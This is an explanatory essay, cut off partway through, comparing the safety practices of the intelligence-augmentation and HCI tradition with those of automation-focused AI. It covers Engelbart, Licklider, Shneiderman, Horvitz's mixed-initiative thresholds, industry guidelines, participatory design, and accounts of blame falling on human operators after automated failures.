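# Did the intelligence augmentation tradition produce different safety practices from automation-focused AI?

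## Two research programmes and how to compare their safety practices

Intelligence augmentation means designing a computer system to increase what a person can do, while the person still does or directs the work. Automation means having a machine do a task that a person used to do. Between 1955 and 1962, researchers in the United States turned each idea into a research programme. The automation programme took the name artificial intelligence (AI). The augmentation programme helped give rise to human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers.

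Augmentation is commonly thought to be safer than automation because a person stays in charge. Jonathan Grudin, an HCI researcher who worked for years inside AI groups, makes a similar point in *AI and HCI* (2009), a history of the two fields. He writes that a computer poses no danger while it remains a tool of people who understand the situation it is used in. Builders can check that this condition holds or simply assume it. Whether builders of assistive systems checked it more often than builders of automatic ones depends on what they did, but the founding texts are still the place to start because they show what each side thought it had to prove.

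### The person and the tools as one system

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out the augmentation programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report to the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research. He wanted to make people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. His first example is an architect working at a three-foot screen with a computer as his "clerk". The architect enters a floor slab and some walls, looks at the hillside site from the road and from above, and moves the whole structure five feet, while the computer does the calculating, storing and redrawing.

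Engelbart proposed to improve more than the computer. He listed four "augmentation means" by which a culture extends people's innate abilities: artifacts (physical objects, from pencils to computers), language (the concepts and symbols a person thinks with), methodology (the procedures a person follows) and training. He studied the person and these means as a single system, which he called H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. Some of the system's processes happen entirely inside the person and some entirely inside the machine, but most of the interesting ones combine the two. If the system solves harder problems than the person could unaided, the system as a whole has become more intelligent.

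This choice of unit means that testing has to measure joint performance, or how well the person and the system do together, because measurements of the machine alone cannot show whether augmentation has worked. Engelbart illustrated the point by making a tool worse. He tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slower, larger and less precise than writing with an ordinary pencil. He argued that a civilisation with only brick pencils would have kept different records and perhaps thought different thoughts. The experiment was slight and had virtually no controls, but it shows that he considered comparisons of the same task with different tools to be relevant evidence.

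The report's other distinctive idea came to be known as bootstrapping. Engelbart recommended augmenting computer programmers first, partly because their work is easy to check by running the program and partly because his own researchers were programmers. Better programming tools would speed up the research that produced them, a loop he called "regenerative". He planned for one group to keep building tools for the researchers themselves, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", while another turned the results into systems for outside users.

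Bootstrapping also changed Engelbart's view of how much testing the work needed. Not long before, he wrote, he would have recommended controlled experiments from the start, with trained subjects, careful monitoring and record-keeping. By 1962 he wanted only enough formal method to tell when an improvement had occurred and to rank two competing innovations. He proposed letting four to six energetic people build tools for their own programming, while a small subgroup watched the whole activity and assessed its progress. He expected real gains to be obvious without sophisticated measurement. If none had appeared after a year or so, he would use more scientific methods.

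This is a reasonable way for a handful of programmers to improve their own editor, because whoever runs into a flaw can fix it, usually the same afternoon. The reasoning does not apply to outside users, who did not build the system and cannot repair it, and the report covers them only briefly. The group serving them would clean up the laboratory model, adapt it to real-world economics and working environments, and offer it as a prototype. Engelbart set no conditions for releasing a system. His laboratory returned to controlled comparison in a 1967 experiment on pointing devices, but the founding plan had made such work optional.

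### Error, harm and control in the 1962 report

*Augmenting Human Intellect* discusses error more than release, and much of that discussion is in a fictional demonstration by a skilled user named Joe. When Joe deletes words, the system keeps them for a short time in case he wants them back. When he considers swapping two steps in the way he files stray notes, he first asks the computer what depends on their order. After about three seconds, it finds that the swap would cripple a feature of his planning review. The computer can also check whether a new statement is inconsistent with the rest of an argument. Joe spends about five minutes of every hour reviewing his own methods, using data the computer has collected on how he works.

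All of these protect users against their own mistakes, which harm their own projects. Engelbart knew that the human component was unreliable. He wrote that unconscious and irrational processes shape much of what people do, that few will admit it, and that researchers would probably have to work around the problem in the first stages. He also expected tools to go wrong, and gave Joe troubleshooting hints for them. The report does not cover the case in which the clerk is wrong and the user believes it. Later researchers named that tendency automation bias, and it is the most obvious way for an advisory system to cause harm.

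Engelbart's report hardly mentions people outside the system. He noted that the outside world interacts with the person and the machine, but placed his "direct concern" within the system. The closest he came to describing a third party at risk was in an example where an architect checks whether sun glare from a building's new windows could blind a driver on the road above. The computer calculates that one window will throw a strong reflection across the road for half an hour after six on midsummer mornings. The building creates this hazard, and the computer helps to find it. Engelbart presents augmentation as a means to safety and never as a possible source of danger.

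Engelbart's account of human control is mixed. The human sets goals, makes policy, supervises performance and is even the system's "proprietor". Yet in one demonstration Joe starts a routine for naming and defining a new concept and remarks that the computer is now "in the executive seat". The computer chooses the questions, and Joe answers them without needing to remember the rules of the analysis. Engelbart also expected the computer's internal representation of a problem to be nearly incomprehensible to a person inspecting it directly. The user would instead see views that the machine assembled on request. Joe can start the process, study the resulting definition and take it apart, but he has little independent access to the representation behind it. Engelbart presented this as a strength because the internal structure could represent ideas more accurately than anything on paper, but someone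 concerned with oversight would see it as a problem.

He was also willing to use the word automation. He thought the next step in human intellectual evolution was to automate the minute-by-minute manipulation of symbols that people do as they think. His system therefore included both augmentation and automation, so a reader cannot classify a product as one or the other by asking whether any part of it is automatic.

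Treating the gaps in a research proposal as policy would be unfair. Engelbart called the framework rudimentary, and in a shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he warned readers to view it as tentative. But the gaps mean that nobody can settle the safety question by citing the founding vision.

### A partnership with an expected end

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, had proposed something similar two years earlier in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which appeared in an engineering journal on human factors. He compared the partnership between people and computers to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. In 1957 he had logged his working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time on preparatory tasks such as finding papers, converting data and plotting graphs.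 He thought computers could take over these tasks, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results.

Licklider also wanted computers to help with decisions in real time, and his example was directing a battle, where the stakes are much higher than in an architect's office. He gave people one job that is recognisably about safety, which was to handle the very improbable situations for which the program has no routine. Each is rare, but he pointed out that their combined probability is often much too large to neglect. The argument is sound, but it depends on a person noticing that the rare situation has arrived and being ready to act, and he offered no test of that.

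Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He thought machines would in due course outdo the human brain at most of what people then considered its own, and he conceded the distant future to "machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". On this account, the case for human control depends on a forecast of which tasks people will do better than machines, and it weakens as machines improve. Keeping a human check for safety requires a different argument, one that still holds when the machine is usually right.

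Licklider also distinguished symbiosis from what he called "semi-automatic" systems. In some large military and industrial installations, designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, and the remaining operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. He observed that these people were there "more to help than to be helped". Such a system has a human in the loop, in the sense that a person must approve or can override what it does, but it still comes from the automation tradition.

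The contrasting aim is older than either text. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked for a two-month, ten-man study in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans, and improve themselves". Both programmes therefore include self-improvement, but only Engelbart's requires people to take part, by learning new ways of working.

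The two aims also need different tests of success. The natural test for a machine meant to solve a problem is whether it solves it, and no user has to be present. In a passage Grudin quotes, McCarthy later wrote that the founders wanted to get away from studying human behaviour and to treat the computer as "a tool for solving certain classes of problems". Both sides thus used the word "tool" from early on, which is one reason to distrust vocabulary as a guide to practice.

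### Why AI and HCI grew apart

The programmes might have merged. In 1962 Licklider became head of the computing office at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the office went on to fund AI lavishly. Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $14 million in 2009 dollars for 1963, and more than $20 million a year by the late 1960s. Grudin finds it ironic that a psychologist who doubted the grand vision of AI did so much to fund it.

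He explains the separation mostly by money and time. Governments sponsored AI and could wait a long time for results, and the research needed expensive mainframes and workstations. HCI relied on companies that made mass-market products and wanted a quick payoff, on machines that many people could afford. The two fields also competed directly for funds and students. Sketchpad, the program that introduced the first graphical user interface, came about because managers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wanted new uses for their big computers after AI's first disappointments around 1960. When governments cut AI funding in the mid-1970s, HCI laboratories opened at Xerox, IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere. SIGCHI, the Association for Computing Machinery's professional group on computer-human interaction, formed in 1982 and held its first conference in 1983.

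Few computer scientists came to that first meeting. Most attendees were cognitive psychologists and human factors engineers, who were used to trying things out on people. Grudin says a central tenet of HCI is that formal rules cannot produce a good interaction of any complexity, so designers must test interfaces with people, early and often. AI researchers focused on better algorithms, and many expected speech and language understanding to make the work on screens and menus pointless, which did not help relations between the fields.

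Human factors was a third community, older than HCI, with its own research on operators of automated equipment. Its methods differed from HCI's largely because it studied different users. Human factors specialists studied people whose jobs required them to use a system, and they typically trained their subjects, ran controlled experiments and used statistics to find small but significant effects. The HCI researchers around SIGCHI designed for people who were new to a product and free to ignore it, and they tested small groups to find the big problems. In the 1980s, the US and British governments paid for human factors studies to find out why so few people used speech systems and expert systems. Much of the user testing of AI products therefore came from outside both programmes.

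The distinction matters for safety because the two methods catch different faults. Suppose five people try a product independently. A flaw that trips one user in three has about an 87 per cent chance of showing up at least once (1 − (2/3)⁵), while a flaw that trips one user in a thousand has about a half per cent chance. Small tests are therefore efficient for finding a confusing menu but nearly useless for finding a rare failure that injures someone, so researchers can test constantly with users and still know little about harm.

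Grudin acknowledges that his social history is written from one perspective and that "HCI" in it mostly means the SIGCHI community. The history explains why the two fields measured different things, but it does not cover accidents or decisions to withhold a product, so it cannot show that either field was safer. It also shows that a project's name can be a poor guide to its tradition. In the 1980s DARPA (formerly ARPA) funded a large AI programme whose researchers promised an autonomous land vehicle, a battlefield management system and a "pilot's associate", which sounds assistive but came from AI research. By the end of the decade, DARPA had spent about $2 billion in 2009 dollars and had none of the three.

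### What counts as a safety practice

In this comparison, a safety practice is a repeated, checkable procedure for testing, overseeing, releasing or withdrawing a system in order to prevent harm. This definition deliberately excludes design philosophies and one-off experiments. An undo command is a safety feature, and it becomes part of a safety practice when the builder regularly checks that it works and that users recover from real mistakes with it. By this standard, Engelbart's report contains several safety features but no safety practice.

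A comparison of testing practices should consider what the builder measured and on whom. Testing the machine alone doesn't measure how well a person and the machine perform together, and testing it with the developers' colleagues provides little evidence of how a tired nurse would perform with it on a night shift. The baseline also matters, because a system may outperform an unaided person but do worse than that person using an older tool.

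Oversight concerns the people who can approve, stop or reverse what a system does. A right to override is easy to write into a manual, so stronger evidence comes from whether these people have the information and time to use it, and from measurements of how many of the machine's errors they catch.

Release covers the decision to make a system available, including who makes it, on what evidence and for which users. It also covers the decision to withdraw the system. Deciding in advance which findings would lead to a withdrawal counts as a safety practice, but a builder who deals with complaints as they arrive may have only good intentions.

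### How to credit a difference to a tradition

Domain, regulator and date can each produce a difference in safety practices, and all three tend to vary with the research tradition. If an aircraft autopilot went through far more testing than a word processor, that would be almost no evidence of a difference between augmentation and automation. A bad autopilot can kill everyone on board, aviation regulators can ground aircraft, and the two products may come from different decades with different expectations. Assistive software developed in offices and automatic control developed around dangerous machinery, so a simple average over the two groups would mostly measure how dangerous their settings were.

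The comparison first requires deciding what belongs to each tradition. If the only evidence is that the seller calls the product an assistant, the comparison concerns assistive framing, the practice of describing a system as help for a person who still makes the decisions. Crediting the augmentation tradition itself requires evidence from outside the marketing that the product descends from it: the designers' training, the methods they adopted, or a habit of measuring the person and the system together.

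Researchers cannot randomly assign products to the two traditions, but some comparisons control for other differences better than others. One of these compares two kinds of product under the same regulator. Medical software is the clearest case, because some programs advise a clinician and others return a result on their own, for similar patients and in the same years. However, the law may require less of software that only advises. If so, a lighter testing record reflects the legal category, and only what makers did beyond the legal minimum is informative.

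Another useful case is a single company that sells some products as assistance and others as automation, such as a carmaker that offers driver assistance and also works on driverless cars. The management, engineering culture and lawyers are roughly the same for both. If testing and release rules still change with the description, the company's intellectual ancestry is a poor explanation for the change. But the description can also affect who pays after a crash, and that alone might account for the difference.

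The remaining comparison follows one product whose use changes over time. An AI assistant may begin by suggesting a sentence or a line of code and end up carrying out long tasks on its own. The relevant evidence is whether new tests and approval steps came before the increase in autonomy (the degree to which the system acts without a person approving each action), after it, or only after something went wrong. Because the date and the ability of the underlying model also change, a change in practice might reflect a more capable model or greater public concern as much as any change in who does the work.

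## The case that designing for human control produced its own safety methods

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued for decades that people can be responsible for what a computer does only if they can predict and direct it. In the strongest form of his argument, human control is an engineering requirement that a product can fail to meet. Designers who accept this have to show users what the machine is doing, let them undo its actions, and watch real users to find out whether they understand it. If a system can injure someone, designers also need to keep records of its behaviour and have an outsider examine them. If builders of assistive systems worked this way, the augmentation tradition would have safety methods of its own. The claim fails if the builders never used these methods or if the methods came from outside the tradition.

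### Direct manipulation against software agents

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) prints excerpts from two conference debates held that year between Shneiderman and Pattie Maes, who directed the Software Agents Group at MIT's Media Laboratory. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, act in small reversible steps and see each result within about a tenth of a second. One of his programs plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days each had waited for a decision on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many had waited much longer. The plot also showed odd lines that his team took for a bug, until clicking on them revealed groups of youths from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate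 such patterns.

Maes wanted software that learns a user's habits, takes the initiative and keeps working while the user does something else. Her group's Letizia read ahead from the current web page and pointed out links the user might like. Another of the group's systems, Kasbah, let people create agents to haggle for them. A user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a second-hand CD, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months. Two hundred people had tried Kasbah, and the group was preparing a trial open to 15,000 at MIT. Maes argued that the web was too large and changeable for anyone to lay out on a screen, that new users had little training, and that people with too much to keep track of always end up delegating.

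She denied that this meant abandoning direct manipulation. An agent operates an application much as its user does, so the user still needs a good interface and must be able to bypass the agent. She conceded that delegating gives up control over details, but said she would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. She required that users understand what the agent does and what its limits are, and that they never feel out of control. Shneiderman said he might have written the slide stating these requirements himself. The exchange weakens any claim that only one side cared about control, since a prominent advocate of agents had accepted nearly the same requirements as he had.

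The most direct discussion of safety came when an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes's safety policy was to keep agents out of dangerous settings. She said she had deliberately worked on problems where errors do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Shneiderman answered that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped. He wanted simple designs, thorough testing and training for every emergency, because people under pressure "can only do what's rehearsed and predictable". This is a much tougher standard than leaving a person in charge. Licklider had given people the job of handling improbable situations, and on Shneiderman's account they would do it badly unless they had practised.

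Shneiderman ended by begging his colleagues to test their systems on real users doing real tasks, through controlled experiments, usability studies or simple observation. He complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision of agents as a topic. Maes replied that agent researchers did build and test complete systems. She agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but did not see why the problem was specific to agents.

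Henry Lieberman, who had built Letizia, returned to the dispute twelve years later in *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities* (2009). He conceded that AI researchers often built interfaces hastily and would benefit from HCI's habit of studying users, testing and redesigning, which supports Shneiderman from the other side of the dispute. But Lieberman thought predictability was overrated. Nobody can say exactly where Microsoft Word will put an inserted picture, and for software that complex he preferred to ask whether the behaviour is reasonable. He also noted that Microsoft had about 8,000 people testing software and still routinely released products with hundreds of known usability problems. A company can therefore adopt user testing on a huge scale without letting the results delay a release.

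### When software should act, ask or wait

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research treated the quarrel as a decision theory problem. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), he set out twelve principles for software in which either the user or the program may take the next step. He illustrated them with LookOut, a program that read each email when the user opened it and predicted whether they would want to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to correct.

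LookOut first estimated the probability, p, that the user had that goal. Horvitz's team trained its text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The program then needed a value between 0 and 1 for each of four outcomes, because it could act or not act, and the user might or might not have the goal. With A for acting and G for the user having the goal, the expected values are:

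Acting: p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)

Not acting: p × u(not A, G) + (1 − p) × u(not A, not G)

The software should act when the first is larger. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G)] / {[u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G)] + [u(A, G) − u(not A, G)]}

The numerator is the loss from acting when the user did not want it, and the denominator is that loss plus the gain from acting when the user did. Suppose a wanted action is worth 1, failing to provide it 0.4, correctly leaving the user alone 1, and an unwanted action 0.1. The loss is then 0.9 and the gain 0.6, so p* = 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, and the program should act only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the user wants the action. If the designer makes a mistaken action easy to undo, so that it is worth 0.7, the loss falls to 0.3 and the threshold to 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

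Horvitz then added the option of asking the user. Asking usually annoys an uninterested user less than an unwanted action would, but it is worth less to an interested user than acting. If asking is worth 0.8 in both cases, the example works out as follows.

| Probability that the user has the goal | Wait | Ask | Act, hard to undo | Act, easy to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
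| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

When an action is hard to undo, the program should wait if the probability that the user wants it is below about 0.33, ask if it is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act if it is higher. When undoing is easy, there is no range in which asking is best. Shneiderman valued reversibility because it keeps users in control, but here it becomes a reason for the software to stop asking for approval. Just above the new threshold for acting, nearly two in three actions will be unwanted. That error rate is tolerable for opening a calendar window, which the user sees and closes, but it would be too high for sending a message to a stranger or for any error the user might overlook, because undo helps only users who notice the mistake in time.

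The values also change with circumstances. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is worse then, and falls when the user is in a hurry and loses more if the program does nothing. Lowering the threshold for hurried users makes sense for a scheduling assistant, but people in a hurry are also likely to check less. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves, and when it could not identify a day and time, it showed a relevant stretch of the calendar instead of guessing at an appointment.

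This method is the strongest support for the view that designing for control produced something new. Testers can check it precisely, for example by measuring whether users wanted a meeting in 60 per cent of the cases where the program estimated a 60 per cent chance. But it has gaps as a safety method. The values describe what is good for the user, so harm to anyone else is left out unless the designer includes it. Horvitz collected data from several users on how long they read a message before opening the calendar, but he reported no trial of how often LookOut acted wrongly or whether the thresholds reduced mistakes. He also built the rule from decision theory and machine learning, with the stated aim of combining both camps' work, so only part of the credit belongs to augmentation research.

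### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman's later work dropped much of the old opposition between AI and intelligence augmentation. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, compared the debate to arguing over how many angels fit on a pinhead. He criticized a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had published in 1978, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Designers had come to read the scale as a trade-off in which every step towards automation reduces human control. He replaced it with two axes, one for the level of automation and one for the level of human control, and argued that good design can often achieve high levels of both.

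He thought some products belonged outside that corner. An airbag has high automation and almost no human control because nobody has time to intervene. He asked for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring of such devices. Piano playing has high human control and little automation because people value the effort of playing. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both.

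A pump that delivers pain relief after surgery shows how the model works. A simple morphine drip gives a fixed amount, with little automation or human control. A more automated pump sets doses using readings from body sensors, which cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for a dose, but blocks another dose for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. In Shneiderman's preferred version, the patient still squeezes the trigger, and software sets a suitable dose and explains the limits. Staff in a hospital control centre also monitor hundreds of these pumps and review their records.

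The limits that prevent an overdose work by taking control away from the patient. Shneiderman accepted this and warned against excessive human control as well as excessive automation. He praised interlocks, such as the one that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor detects that the plane is on the ground. "Human control" in his model therefore covers several people with different powers, and a product does not become safer just because its immediate user can do more.

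His main case of excessive automation was MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It relied on a single sensor and was missing from the manual, and pilots had no training in overriding it. The omission from the manual and the lack of training fit his argument closely. The reliance on a single sensor was a lack of redundancy, which an engineer with no interest in human control would also have condemned.

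The model's serious weakness is its lack of objective measures of control and autonomy, which Shneiderman acknowledged by calling for them. Without such measures, two reviewers can put the same car in different corners of the model, and after a crash it is easy to conclude that human control must have been too low. Even his everyday examples are hard to classify. He offered digital cameras as a success on both axes, since the camera adjusts itself while the user chooses the picture. But in 1997, a colleague used Shneiderman's own autofocus camera to photograph the debate with Maes, and almost every shot was blurred because the focusing point was on a background poster. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for not explaining the camera, but also blamed the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer, for a design that gave too little feedback. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026)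 still applies the model to failures from over-automation and over-control.

### Activity logs, near misses and outside review

The proposals that come closest to safety practices concern organisations more than interface design. In *Human-Centered AI* (2021), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman called for the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot. After a failure, investigators could reconstruct what the machine did and recommend changes to its design or to operators' training. He wanted near misses recorded and investigated in the same way. In a near miss, something goes wrong but nobody is harmed, so studying it can expose a fault before it injures anyone.

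He expanded the plan to fifteen recommendations in a Viewpoint article for Communications of the ACM. Software teams would keep audit trails and test for errors and bias. Their organisations would report failures and hold regular review meetings, often monthly. Outside bodies, which need not be regulators, would provide independent oversight. Accounting firms could audit AI projects, and insurers could set conditions for covering them. *Maintaining Control Over AI*, a published response to the 2021 essay, urged organisations to carry out a formal review before deployment and to report publicly on it.

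Shneiderman hoped the fifteen recommendations would start discussions leading to "validated, refined, and widely implemented practices". He did not present them as a description of what the industry did, and he described releasing partially tested software as the current practice. He could point to internal review processes for AI at Google, Microsoft and Facebook, but their existence does not show that they ever stopped a product. He also reported that critics considered the recommendations luxuries most software teams could not afford, and expected companies under competitive pressure to make only a modest and fleeting commitment to them.

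These procedures began outside HCI. Shneiderman took the flight recorder from civil aviation, and he modeled incident reporting on NASA's system for aviation and the US Food and Drug Administration's system for adverse events. His review boards resembled those in hospitals. He contributed the argument for bringing these procedures into AI and the idea that designers should build the records and displays from the start.

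Shneiderman's devotion to testing has a similar history. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) presents him as Engelbart's modern heir because both treat the computer as a tool under a person's command, and Shneiderman objects to calling computers teammates. But in the 2021 essay he recalled that he had been enthusiastic about AI as an undergraduate. While teaching at a community college, he saw how differently people struggled with things he found obvious, and at Indiana University a young psychologist, Richard Mayer, trained him in experiments on human subjects. This fits Grudin's account of a field full of psychologists. The case for a distinct testing habit in HCI is strong, but the habit owes at least as much to psychology as to Engelbart's programme.

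### Microsoft's guidelines and the teams that use them

Twenty years after his paper, Horvitz and a dozen colleagues tried to turn the advice accumulated since then into a checklist in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019). They began with 168 candidate recommendations from industry, research papers and public articles. They also examined existing products and compared their themes with customer reviews and bug reports. Three team members sorted the candidates into 35 concepts. The team then dropped concepts that were too vague ("build trust"), too specific ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI, which left 20.

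Eleven team members next spent an hour looking for examples and violations of the draft guidelines in 13 products and features. The team used their findings to cut the list to 18. In the main study, 49 design practitioners tried the guidelines on 20 popular products and judged whether each guideline was relevant and clear. The team then reworded some guidelines and had experts check the revisions. Eight of the final 18 correspond to principles in Horvitz's 1999 paper. Under the guidelines, a system should make clear what it can do and how often it may be wrong, let users easily dismiss its services and correct its errors, do less when in doubt, and update its behaviour cautiously.

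Microsoft's guidelines were careful work by the standards of the genre. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) examined guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple and found that only Microsoft explicitly described how it had developed and evaluated its own. The evaluation showed that designers could understand the advice and recognise it in music recommenders, navigation apps and fitness trackers, but it did not compare injuries or user errors between products that followed the guidelines and products that ignored them.

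The way the team chose guidelines also suited usability better than safety. Two early draft guidelines called for informing users when to take control and falling back on a human where appropriate. The evaluators found few products that did either, so the team merged both into the general advice to do less when in doubt. That suits a short list that designers can recognise in existing products, but a safety engineer might have kept the two rules because so few products followed them.

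Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page now includes a library of examples and a workbook for deciding which guidelines to prioritize and how to implement them. The guidelines are therefore a planning aid, and a team can still release a product that ignores some of them.

There is fuller evidence on how practitioners use a rival document, Google's People + AI Guidebook. In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 designers, user researchers and product managers from 23 teams in 14 organisations. Some worked on serious applications, including medical diagnosis, fraud detection and the screening of job applicants. The interviewees used the guidebook to solve design problems, educate themselves, write internal guidance, settle differences between departments and win support from colleagues. They wanted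 more help at the beginning of a project, when a team decides which problem AI should solve, because a well-designed interface does not make an unneeded product useful.

So product teams do use such guidelines, and some have rewritten them as their own internal rules. The interviews cannot show how common this is, because Yildirim and colleagues recruited people who already had experience with the guidebook, and 16 of the 31 worked at Google. They could not recruit any engineers or data scientists, the people most likely to control a model's behaviour. Two of the researchers had helped develop guidelines of this kind, though they did not conduct the interviews. The researchers studied how practitioners used the guidebook and did not try to measure whether it improved their products.

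### A say for the people who have to use the system

Participatory design grew out of projects by researchers and Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s. It gave workers a part in deciding what to build, whereas user testing shows whether people can use a product that somebody else has decided to build. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to fears that computers would replace skilled workers or strip the skill from their jobs. Designers studied how people already worked, workers learned what the technology could do, and the two groups tried out alternatives together. The researchers favoured a "tool perspective", in which skilled workers control the technology, over a "system perspective", in which the technology shapes and limits what they do.

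In principle this could catch hazards that a usability test would miss. Before the hospital buys a new ward system, a nurse who helps plan it can object that nobody will have time to check its output at night. But the movement's stated aims were democracy at work and respect for skill, and preventing injury was at most a by-product. The movement also began as a response to automation, in workplaces where unions had the power to bargain. Its procedures therefore draw a good deal on labour politics, which Engelbart's report had left out.

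AI developers have adopted the vocabulary of participatory design more readily than they have transferred power to participants. Elmqvist and colleagues, who advocate this approach, cite a review which found that most participation in AI projects comes after developers have made the main technical choices. Another review found that most projects inform or consult people without sharing decisions with them. Some projects do better, including one that built translation systems for more than 30 African languages with contributors who had no formal training. But ordinary communities cannot take part in training a model that costs over a billion dollars, and Elmqvist and colleagues mostly confine their proposals to systems that others build on top of such models.

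### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Professionals can also try to stop a dangerous system from the outside. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began at Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory that did much to develop the graphical interface. This origin might suggest that the group publicly voiced the augmentation tradition's ethical concerns. The career of Terry Winograd, one of its founding members, seems to support that reading. He made his name in AI with SHRDLU, a program that discussed toy blocks in English, then became a critic of the field and moved to HCI. He was CPSR's national president from 1987 to 1990.

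When Vendelø (2002) asked Winograd in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* whether founding CPSR had anything to do with his leaving AI, he replied that "the two issues are really separate". CPSR grew out of fear of nuclear war, at a time when physicians, educators, architects and psychologists were forming similar organisations without needing a theory of augmentation. It took up the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US plan for a missile shield, because its members thought the plan rested on false assumptions about what computers could do.

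Winograd trained in AI, though he was only one founder and other members may have come to CPSR by a different route. The founders' meeting at PARC does not show what they believed about people and machines. Winograd described CPSR as political rather than philosophical, and said it never took up the question of whether AI in general was a good or bad idea. Publicly opposing a weapons programme is also different from testing or withdrawing one's own products.

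## The case that "assistive" is a label that shifts blame and lightens scrutiny

Calling a product assistive costs its maker almost nothing, but the displays, undo functions and user trials that Shneiderman asked for are expensive. Sceptics argue that once a maker names a person as the decision-maker, that person becomes the obvious one to blame when something goes wrong, and the maker often faces lighter legal requirements. The maker can gain both benefits without changing its software, even if the person can't really control the system. It then has less reason to find out how well the person and the software work together.

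This argument makes one claim about blame and another about scrutiny, and evidence for the first is not automatically evidence for the second.

### The person nearest to the failure

The claim about blame owes most to the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that people in highly automated systems can end up protecting the technology instead. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, which preserves the technology's reputation.

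Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. The press blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

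The second is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this plane. The French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems, while American news outlets concentrated on the pilots.

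Certification helps explain why the pilot gets the blame. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, no certificate covers the failure, and the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls.

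In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever the software was driving. Within days the police chief suggested Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was hardly blameless, since police believed she had been streaming a television show. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that usually works and taking over at the last moment, which human factors researchers had long known people do badly.

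These cases show that responsibility can stay with a person who has lost most of the control. They don't show how often this happens, because Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. In her counterexample, the press blamed the computer when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The operators couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to look for the cause before the story became public. Elish also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, so a system can treat its operators unfairly and still save lives.

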